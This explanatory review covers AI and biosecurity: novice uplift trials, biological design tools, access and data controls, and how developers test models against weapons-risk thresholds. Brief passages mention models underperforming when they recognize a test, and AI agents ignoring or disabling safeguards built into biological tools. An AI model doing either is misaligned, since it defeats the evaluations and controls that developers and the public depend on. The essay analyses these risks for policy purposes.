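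Forecasters reacted in the same measured way to an imagined trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. That result would have slightly more than doubled their median estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7 percent. They expected little change if the trial were actually repeated, with 7 percent of the AI group succeeding in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts are opinions about risk, not measurements, but they are still useful because the forecasters stated in advance how a given result would change their minds, which makes the result harder to explain away later.

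### Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier?

An obvious explanation for the trial's result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge that a chatbot couldn't supply in words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful than they had first thought, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

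This fits Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that weapons programs depend on experience and teamwork that outsiders can't get from documents, and that many failed for lack of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, was similarly sceptical about AI. It found that studies of the danger were at an early stage, often speculative and limited in their methods, and that they didn't show an immediate risk from the models of the time. Both works are right that having information is not the same as being able to use it. But the review predates the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, which address some of its criticisms of method.

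Trained scientists use AI a great deal, but even they seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks. This finding comes from a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

The case against relying on tacit knowledge has become stronger, partly because of further analysis of the same trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them, a problem that people could solve entirely on a computer.

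The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. Another 27 used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and four others chose the wrong method. In the original data, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, because many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the practical part was as high as 41 percent (12 in 29), rather than the 21 percent (12 in 56) suggested by the original data.

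Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice, which better models can correct.

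Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but their evidence is the advice that the newer models give, which novices would still have to understand and follow. The analysis also covers only one of the three core tasks. Reflection wrote in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models, which would test this more directly.

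*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues more broadly that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a long procedure in the right order, or to recognize common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. The paper accepts that this last skill is a real barrier but argues that a dangerous project may not need it. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basic skills, it cites the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living organisms.

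The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But fewer than 7 percent of them completed all three core tasks. Someone who can learn each skill may still fail to combine them. Most of the graduates and competitors whom Jia and colleagues mention had teachers, laboratories and classmates, which a solitary attacker would lack.

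Their argument also complicates the case for strict limits on models. If people can learn basic laboratory skills from videos in a few weeks, a chatbot adds little at the stages that require only those skills, and the danger comes mostly from sources that already exist. AI would matter most for the judgment that takes years to acquire. The most relevant tests of marginal risk therefore check whether a model can work out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed, and whether a person at the bench can act on the answer.

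Righetti's position is more cautious than either side's. The METR post says the trial should lower estimates of the risk from current models, since most experts had expected more uplift, but that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in practice because they measure the model and the user together, and users take time to learn. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined it. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, in which case a trial that starts when the model comes out will miss some of its eventual effect.

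Automation could remove the need for the user to do the lab work by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one demonstration in a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a robot, which then successfully assembled DNA. This shows that a step can stop depending on tacit knowledge once a machine can carry it out from written instructions. It doesn't show that a robot can replace a skilled technician, because it was a single procedure with suitable equipment already in place. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies the physical stages as the main obstacle for now but predicts that AI tools and automation will lower several barriers at once, which is the change that multiplied the risk by nine in the four-stage example.

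People with some university training in biology may need closer watching than novices. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could gain more from models than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can spot wrong answers. They also start with better chances at every stage, so they need less help to reach a dangerous level. A trial of 153 novices can't measure how much trained users would gain. METR warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in new research, and the work needs closer supervision.

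## What can specialized biology models add?

Biological design tools work with biological data rather than ordinary language. A user typically enters a protein sequence, a stretch of DNA or a description of the shape a protein should have, and gets back a prediction or a new sequence. The tool doesn't explain how to make the result or why an experiment failed, so it mostly helps experts. In Sandbrink's terms, chatbots lower the barriers to causing harm, while design tools raise the ceiling, which is the worst harm an expert could cause.

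Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people could cause an outbreak that kills a million, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If a chatbot raises the number of people with this ability to 10,000, the expected toll rises to 10,000. It also rises to 10,000 if a biological design tool lets the original 1,000 people cause an outbreak ten times as deadly. But if all 10,000 people could use the design tool, the toll would be 100,000, because the two effects multiply. Whether only experts can use these tools therefore matters about as much as what the tools can do.

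### Experts and states

Sandbrink's argument that design tools could increase the maximum harm from a pathogen rests on the hypothesis that evolution forces natural pathogens to trade off how easily they spread against how much harm they do. If so, design tools might one day produce a pathogen worse than any that would evolve naturally. He thought an attack with such a pathogen unlikely, because very few people want to cause as much death as possible and the design would be original research that needs many rounds of testing. He also worried about governments, which have usually found biological weapons too unpredictable to use. Tools that made an agent easier to control would partly remove that objection. They would help much less with agents such as anthrax, which are difficult to produce and deliver in large amounts.

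Access controls are least effective at stopping experts and states, because they often have legitimate reasons to use a tool or the skill to find another way in. Sandbrink put more faith in countering groups through intelligence and police work, and in countering states through stronger norms and better methods of tracing attacks. If only experts could misuse design tools, that would be a good reason not to spend much effort on controlling access to those tools.

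The distinction is still common. Participants drew it at a January 2026 workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026). Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest in the long term.

### Agents that run the tools

Sandbrink expected the line between chatbots and biological design tools to blur once chatbots could operate the tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how far this has happened. They first asked seven leading models, working as agents, which tool suited a given task. Many scored around 80 percent on plain questions, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic design problem, even after the researchers allowed for refusals.

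The agents then tried simple exercises with two tools, one that predicts how viral proteins might escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. Agents could operate both, but most didn't succeed every time, and their success rate varied by protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working without supervision. These failures are a weak basis for reassurance because developers are trying to fix the same faults for their ordinary software customers.

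Giving the agents more biological detail didn't reliably improve their results. This may mean that a user's knowledge of biology matters less for operating a tool than it used to, though the exercises were too simple to show whether it matters for difficult design work.

The hosted models often refused to help, particularly with tasks involving viral proteins. The chatbot's safeguards therefore also limit access to design tools for novices who can't use them unaided. Safeguards built into the tools themselves seem less promising. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that these are unlikely to be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It also says non-experts may use agents to assemble or adapt small biological tools, which no limit on published tools would prevent.

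Sandbrink's distinction still describes two kinds of harm, but it no longer divides software neatly into two groups. A novice can now use an AI agent to get a design from a tool made for experts. The novice still can't easily tell a good design from a bad one, and must then make and test it, the stage where most participants in the Active Site trial struggled. Even so, the argument that access controls are pointless because only experts matter is weaker than it was in 2023.

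### What has worked in the laboratory

Design tools have been most successful with single proteins. They have sped up the design of antibodies and antivenoms, and one model produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with its nearest known relative.

In 2025, researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. They started from a small, well-known bacteriophage, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues call this an important transition from designing parts to designing whole working biological systems. They also cite later work in which Evo 2's viable designs stayed within a narrow range of known viruses, and studies that found its sequences lack some features of real genomes, such as large-scale organization.

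A virus that could cause a human pandemic would have to multiply in people, spread between them, make them ill and evade their immunity. A model that achieves one of these doesn't necessarily achieve the others. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. A secret program wouldn't publish its results, but academic work is usually a fair guide to what the tools can do.

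The most authoritative assessment, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological tools, because most studies had looked at chatbots. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the assessment, explains that current tools can design simple molecules such as toxins but are far from being able to create new self-replicating pathogens. The main reason is a shortage of data. How severe a disease is and how well it spreads depend on many interactions between a pathogen, its host and their surroundings, and nobody has measured these interactions well or often enough to train a reliable model.

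That is reassuring for now, but ordinary medical research is trying to remove this obstacle. Better data on why some infections are severe would help doctors and vaccine designers, but would also help a model learn what the academies say it can't yet predict.

Manheim and colleagues at RAND also asked where the theoretical limits lie. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Lee and colleagues cite the study to support their warning that AI may pose significant biosecurity risks. A Delphi panel can show where specialists agree, which is useful when experiments would be dangerous, but its members rely on the same limited data as everyone else.

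### Counting the tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025, is the broadest survey so far. It identified 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

The index then examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

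| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: high concern | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: needs a case-by-case assessment | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | 29 | 51% |

The 23 percent applies only to the leading tools. The 13 red tools are about 1 percent of all the tools identified, though some of the 1,050 not examined closely might also deserve a red rating. A rating describes what a tool could contribute to misuse, not measured uplift.

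The figures on access are more worrying. Of the 57 tools, 47 had at least one open-source component, and eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source. The index found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and how freely available it was, so developers were apparently not restricting access to the riskier tools.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that outsiders can't check the individual ratings, because the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed in detail. The secrecy is defensible, since a ranked list would help an attacker choose tools, but it also means that a university group may not know that its own tool is on the list. RAND plans a continuously updated successor with a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools, though only trusted government users will see the detailed assessments.

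### Why release limits fit these tools poorly

Limits set before release suit chatbot companies that spend heavily on training, run their models on their own computers and employ safety teams. Few makers of biological design tools fit this description. Many are academic groups, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that they work in many jurisdictions, which makes both self-regulation and enforcement harder.

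Governments can't easily pick out the risky models by size either. A 2023 White House executive order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they had used mainly biological data. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report for the research consortium EBRC, Rivera (2025) compared two well-known tools with the lower threshold. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, exceeded it with 1.38 × 10²³ operations. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, about 1/470 of the threshold.

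Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting the structure of existing ones, so the rule would have covered the less worrying tool and missed the more worrying one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because small models can be very good. In a public comparison of 72 models that predict the effects of mutations, a simple model with a handful of parameters came tenth, ahead of some much larger ones. Computing power is a poor proxy for the risk from these tools, though it appeals to regulators because they can measure it.

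Rivera prefers capability thresholds. To set them, officials would first have to say which abilities are dangerous, but Rivera finds little shared understanding of how anyone would misuse a design tool. Officials would also need tests, and few exist. Developers usually measure how well a model's ranking of proteins matches laboratory results, but a good match reveals little about how dangerous the model is. Some tests based on genetic sequences are worse, because a model can pass them by picking up simple statistical patterns, according to Chan and colleagues.

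In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis explain why biological models are harder to test than chatbots. Testers can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but they can't fully judge a new protein or genome on a computer. Someone has to make it, and testing the most dangerous designs would itself be hazardous. They suggest finding the closest safe substitute, and want governments to provide central tests so that the burden doesn't fall on each developer.

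Many protein designers have a more basic objection to limits. At a workshop in January 2025, several argued that a design is only a prediction and can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually involves testing many designs that fail. On this view, controls belong on orders for synthetic DNA. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects designs to become more reliable, so that fewer need testing. Rivera also thinks it would be better to stop a threat at the design stage than to wait for a physical one.

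### Leaving data out

If developers can't reliably test a finished tool, they can try to keep it from learning anything dangerous by leaving some data out of its training. For the published version of ESM3, a protein model, developers removed sequences that might be of concern, including proteins unique to viruses. The model's general performance hardly changed, but it was clearly worse than an unfiltered version at predicting how well altered viral proteins would work.

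The protection from excluding data doesn't last once the weights are public. Scientists have retrained both the original Evo and Evo 2 on the kind of data their developers had left out. For Evo 2, the data came from 110 viruses that infect humans. The retrained Evo 2 gained only a modest ability, so the exclusion still had some effect. Testers also got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large share of their attempts.

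Rivera concludes that leaving out data works only when the developer also controls the weights, and that it shouldn't be the main safeguard. For a published model, leaving out data stops casual users but only delays determined ones, who can retrain it. It also leaves vaccine researchers with a worse model unless they retrain it too.

### Restricting the data itself

A related proposal is to control access to the sensitive data. This suits biology models better than chatbots, which learn from text that anyone can collect. Biological data are comparatively scarce, and the academies' assessment suggests that missing data are the main limit on the most dangerous abilities.

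Rivera bases this on All of Us, a US health research program that links people's genomes to their medical histories. Anyone can see the summary data. To see more, researchers need an institution that takes responsibility for them, and must complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. They do this once rather than for every project. They can then analyze the data on the program's own computers, where it can see some of what they do.

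The All of Us research program restricts access to data to protect patients' privacy. Its success shows that scientists will accept such restrictions, but not that the restrictions would stop a capable attacker, who might well have a university post. They also wouldn't affect data that people have already downloaded. They would be most useful for new measurements of how pathogens spread and cause disease, if funders agreed on the terms before the work began. Scientists at poorer institutions would be hindered most, because rich laboratories can produce their own data or get privileged access to someone else's.

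### Managed access to the tools

Biosecurity specialists often propose managed access to specialized biology models. NTI's framework would have developers sort these models by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. Managed access is particularly useful for design tools because it prevents outsiders from retraining them.

Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong safeguard for current design tools. Most academic groups can't afford to run a secure service and aren't equipped to decide which applicants to trust. Scientists also often need to retrain a tool for their own problem, which managed access prevents. When AlphaFold 3 first appeared, outsiders could use it only through a website that allowed ten submissions a day, and even the journal's reviewers didn't get the code. Researchers complained in an open letter that nobody could properly check the claims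 and that others would waste time rebuilding the model, as scientists had already done with its predecessor.

Cost is a weaker objection if the controls are narrow. Suppose a secure service costs $500,000 a year per tool. Covering all 1,107 tools in the Global Risk Index would cost about $554m a year, but covering only the 13 red ones would cost $6.5m, which a government could easily pay. Rivera and Sandbrink both suggest publicly funded hosting, and Rivera would use the US national laboratories, which protect classified research. But eight of the 13 red tools are already fully open source, so managed access could do little about them and would matter mainly for their successors.

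### Watching for warning signs

The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy that starts with no restrictions. The US Defense Department and AI Safety Institute would watch for particular datasets and abilities. For example, if researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and disease severity, officials would evaluate whether AI models can predict a virus's severity or design for it. If a model can predictably generate a new virus that replicates, they would assess the risk of weapons development.

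This hardly hinders open science, and it doesn't require anyone to guess years ahead which abilities will matter. It also fits the evidence that data are the bottleneck, since an important new dataset may appear well before anyone has trained a good model on it.

The weakness of the academies' if-then approach is in the responses it proposes. All four of the academies' examples call for evaluating, assessing or watching, and none commits anyone to restrict a dataset or a tool. Karnofsky's if-then commitments for AI companies, by contrast, attach a particular safeguard to each condition. Monitoring alone may also come too late, because people will have copied a public dataset before officials finish their evaluation.

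The conditions also need more precise wording. The academies published their assessment in April 2025, and researchers made the AI-designed bacteriophages later that year. These were new viruses that could replicate, so they arguably met part of the last condition within months. Officials would have to decide, before the next such result, whether 16 working designs count as "predictably" and whether a virus that infects only bacteria should count at all.

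## Can a threshold be tested before release?

The National Academies' conditions for biological tools depend on words such as "predictably", for which nobody has specified a test. Developers of general-purpose models have a similar problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, and they have to decide whether each new model has reached them, but the evidence has rarely been conclusive.

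### If this ability, then these safeguards

The companies' thresholds resemble Karnofsky's if-then commitments. The main example in his Carnegie Endowment paper is a model whose advice would give people without expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop determined attackers from getting that advice, and would have to keep the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release or even store the model.

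Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who expect such models soon and people who doubt they will ever exist. If the doubters are right, the commitment requires little more than some testing.

To apply a threshold, a developer describes a threat, chooses tests for it and decides in advance which result will trigger a response. If the developer judges that the model has produced that result, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.

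Choosing the tests is difficult because nobody can run the best one. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some money, time and basic equipment, and ask them to make and release a weapon. Some would have the model and others only the internet and textbooks. He suggests substitutes. Volunteers can do laboratory work with harmless stand-ins, as they later did in the Active Site trial. A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise novices by chat, which shows where advice matters most. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

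A question test is informative mainly when the model fails it, because failing shows that the model lacks necessary knowledge. A model that passes may still lack the practical skill to apply what it knows.

Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required when a model seems close to the dangerous ability, before it clearly has it. Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a sixfold margin for model growth. A year later, the company replaced that figure with more general requirements and admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from the dangerous ability.

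### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds in the table come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which recorded them in July 2026. Anthropic's come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that month and was still the latest version in mid-November. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Harm | Compared with |
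|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors | Creation of known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
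| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no one if the model can do the technical work alone | A highly dangerous new threat | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Events comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's level are roughly the same, and all concern people with modest skills or resources. The companies agree less about more expert attackers. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical or Anthropic's CB-2, and OpenAI had not yet published tests that would show when a model reaches Critical.

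Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm expected from a model, while OpenAI's depends on the model's ability. In principle, a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold because it can teach a novice, yet stay below Google DeepMind's because very few people would misuse it.

The choice of baseline can also decide the result. Suppose that 2 percent of novices could complete a difficult task with the tools of 2021, 4 percent with the best models of 2023, and 6 percent with a new model. The new model triples the success rate relative to the 2021 baseline but raises it only 1.5-fold relative to the 2023 one, so if the threshold were a doubling, the model would cross it only against the older baseline. An old, fixed baseline catches small increases that add up, but it is a poor measure of marginal risk.

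Anthropic's lower threshold used to have a clear baseline. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 version, which compared full access to a model with the online resources available in 2023, for people with funding and up to a year but no specialized expertise. The current text of CB-1 omits these details, so whoever applies it has to choose the comparison.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul in May 2024. Raman and colleagues quote the commitments' requirement that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But by April 2026 Anthropic was writing that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the CB-1 threshold.

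### Claude Opus 4: a risk that Anthropic couldn't rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards combined filters on answers with tighter security for the weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In internal tests, the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, and the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to use it to make a pandemic virus.

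"Might" was enough because the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to add the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. This is a *rule-out standard*, which requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model doesn't need them. A *rule-in standard* requires them only once someone shows that the model needs them.

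The two standards can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. In the Active Site trial, AI multiplied novices' chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a developer had set its limit at a doubling. The interval includes 2, so the trial didn't show whether the true figure was above or below the limit. The model would therefore pass under a rule-in standard, which requires safeguards only if the figure is shown to be above the limit, but not under a rule-out standard, which requires them unless the figure is shown to be below it.

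Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards only if it had evidence that the model was clearly too weak to help, such as poor scores on easy tests or a trial whose whole interval lay below the limit. Proof that the model had crossed the threshold would have called for the same ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic would have needed to find that those safeguards didn't work or weren't ready, or that the model needed stronger ones, to hold it back.

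A rule-out standard is fairly easy to accept when failing it means adding a filter that raises running costs by a few percent, but it would be far harder to accept if failing meant cancelling the release, because tests can seldom prove that a capable model is harmless.

Anthropic also had some freedom to decide what its safeguards had to achieve. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and less from an employee stealing the model. That is plausible, but Anthropic was changing a standard it also had to meet, and it did so in the same month as a release.

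### Mythos 5: significant help, but not enough

CB-2 was already hard to apply in April 2026. It then covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that on a literal reading "many models already" gave such help. It thought this reading missed the risk it was worried about, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

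It did so on May 26. To reach the new CB-2, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. With such a model, a well-resourced team could carry out an entire project, from designing an agent to deploying it, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold requires less harm than before, comparable to COVID-19 rather than far beyond it, but much more help from the model.

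Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Under the old wording, read literally, Anthropic would have come close to admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. The revision probably didn't change the verdict, because Anthropic had already judged Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview to be below the old threshold, but it removed a conflict between the wording and the verdict.

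It is hard to say what evidence would have led Anthropic to decide that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2. The model would have to replace the specialist throughout the project, so one missing or doubtful step is enough to justify "not crossed". For example, an assessor might be 80 percent sure, for each step of a six-step project, that the model could replace the specialist. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only about 26 percent sure that it could do so at all six, so the verdict would be "probably not crossed" despite strong evidence about every step. Under a rule-out standard, a 26 percent chance of help with a weapon as deadly as a pandemic would be far too high to dismiss.

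An experiment that carried out the full project would show whether a model had crossed the threshold, but it would require making the weapon. A developer acting in good faith could therefore keep judging its improving models to be below the threshold until someone used such a weapon.

The verdict may have had little effect on what Anthropic did, because the company added protections against both kinds of threat anyway. If a model does cross CB-2, Anthropic currently plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats. Neither step requires it to hold the model back. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at that point, including security good enough to stop well-resourced thieves, but it doesn't promise to do so alone.

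### Why the tests seldom settle the matter

Many of the quicker tests are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate a fairly capable model from a very capable one. By August 2025, GPT-5 had saturated a set of long written questions about every stage of a biological attack. Anthropic (2026) called the result a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those passes aren't a strong argument that the risk is high. Laboratory trials provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

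Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best one. If a model gives a workable answer 20 percent of the time, a tester who asks once will probably see a failure, but someone who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one. The attacker would still have to recognize which answer was right. Novices are bad at this and experts are better, so the gap between one attempt and ten matters most for thresholds like CB-2.

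Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Karnofsky points out that a model may seem able to solve a problem when it has only memorized something similar from its training data. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions off the public internet.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that recent system cards report growing awareness of this kind, and that a model might then perform below its true ability. A rule-out standard doesn't protect against this, because a poor result would persuade the developer that safeguards are unnecessary. If the model underperforms whenever it is tested, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

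Developers also judge their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy make the final decision on the risk reports the company publishes every three to six months. The board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve a report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Crossing CB-2 would not by itself require such a review, though the trust can ask for one.

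Anthropic also requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete report, and it lets staff report violations anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. These measures make it harder to hide a bad result, but they do less to stop managers with a product to launch from sincerely interpreting an ambiguous result in the more convenient way.

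### Warning levels in between

One proposed remedy is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as final limits and add warning levels between them. Each level would address a particular bottleneck, such as the need for an expert to correct mistakes, and depend on something a developer can measure. For example, a company could commit to widening its filters if teams with the model finished a harmless design project in half the usual time, or if experts had to correct fewer than one in ten of the model's suggestions.

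With only a final limit, incomplete evidence favors the conclusion that a model hasn't crossed it, because a missing step counts against crossing. Adding a warning level would make progress on one step enough to require a response, and a company that didn't want to respond would have to explain why. Outsiders could also check the decision more easily, because the company would have published the trigger before seeing the result.

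Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024. It argued that such tests may miss new risks or turn out much stricter than the threshold they stand for, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now prefers to require a strong argument for safety and let developers decide how to make it. The company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

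Its objection is strong against a permanent list of tests. If a company had tied its safeguards to those long written questions in 2024, every leading model would now trigger them. But a developer could revise its warning levels once a year and still commit to them before each release. Anthropic accepts the principle in its threshold for another risk, automated AI research, where it says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured levels with less demanding safeguards.

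Informal warning levels already exist, such as the alert that led Google DeepMind to add protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Anthropic treats a doubling of scores in its expert trials as a signal of concern. It also tested Mythos Preview on predicting what biological sequences do and on designing sequences. The model outscored 75 percent of the human participants on design, which the company called an early indicator of CB-2 ability, necessary but not sufficient.

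A warning level can still fail if the measurement is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 fell just short of a doubling, but the trial was so small that the shortfall may have been chance. It would be safer to trigger the response when the upper end of the uncertainty interval passes 2x. That would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if the response is a wider filter or closer monitoring, but much less so if it is a long delay.

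### A common minimum for hacking but not for biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* aims to replace the companies' separate wordings with a common minimum that outsiders could check, and it partly succeeds for cyberattacks. The proposed test is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. A model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed the whole attack within a fixed amount of computing and a number of attempts that the testers had set beforehand. No model did so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

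To avoid depending on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This adds less protection than it seems to, because a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end of the paper's Clopper-Pearson interval above zero. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. For a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, it is about 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in 50. Still, two testers who agreed on the number of attempts would be applying the same rule, which isn't true of a threshold worded as "significantly help".

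The paper concludes that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum for biology. A suitable test would need to leave room for scores to rise, be accepted beyond one company, and cover the whole path to an attack. Each of the leading candidates fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

| Test | Room for scores to rise? | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Several companies | Practical knowledge at one stage |
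| Long written questions about attacks | No | OpenAI, with an outside firm | Early planning |
| Questions about faulty laboratory protocols | A little | OpenAI | Troubleshooting on paper |
| Predicting and designing what sequences do | Yes | Anthropic | An early sign of expert-level design |
| Uplift trials with experts | Not applicable | Anthropic | Most of the path, but outsiders can't repeat them |

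The simulated network works as a test because a model can attack it from start to finish without hurting anyone. Biology has no equivalent, because computer tests leave out the physical work, and laboratory trials use harmless substitutes and cover only some of the stages.

Researchers also can't check their estimates against real attacks, as they can for hacking, so they have to rely on expert judgment. RAND, NTI and other groups have asked experts for such estimates, but no published exercise combines separate estimates for every stage of an attack, an explicit baseline and acceptance by several companies. According to the paper, the field therefore has methods but lacks a standard one.

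It does describe what a minimum for biology might look like. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and work out the overall increase for each. The threshold might apply, and safeguards would then be due, if more than 10% of the simulations showed at least a doubling. The increase would also have to come from the practical stages where attackers now tend to fail, because models already give so much help with information that counting it would make the threshold apply to nearly every model.

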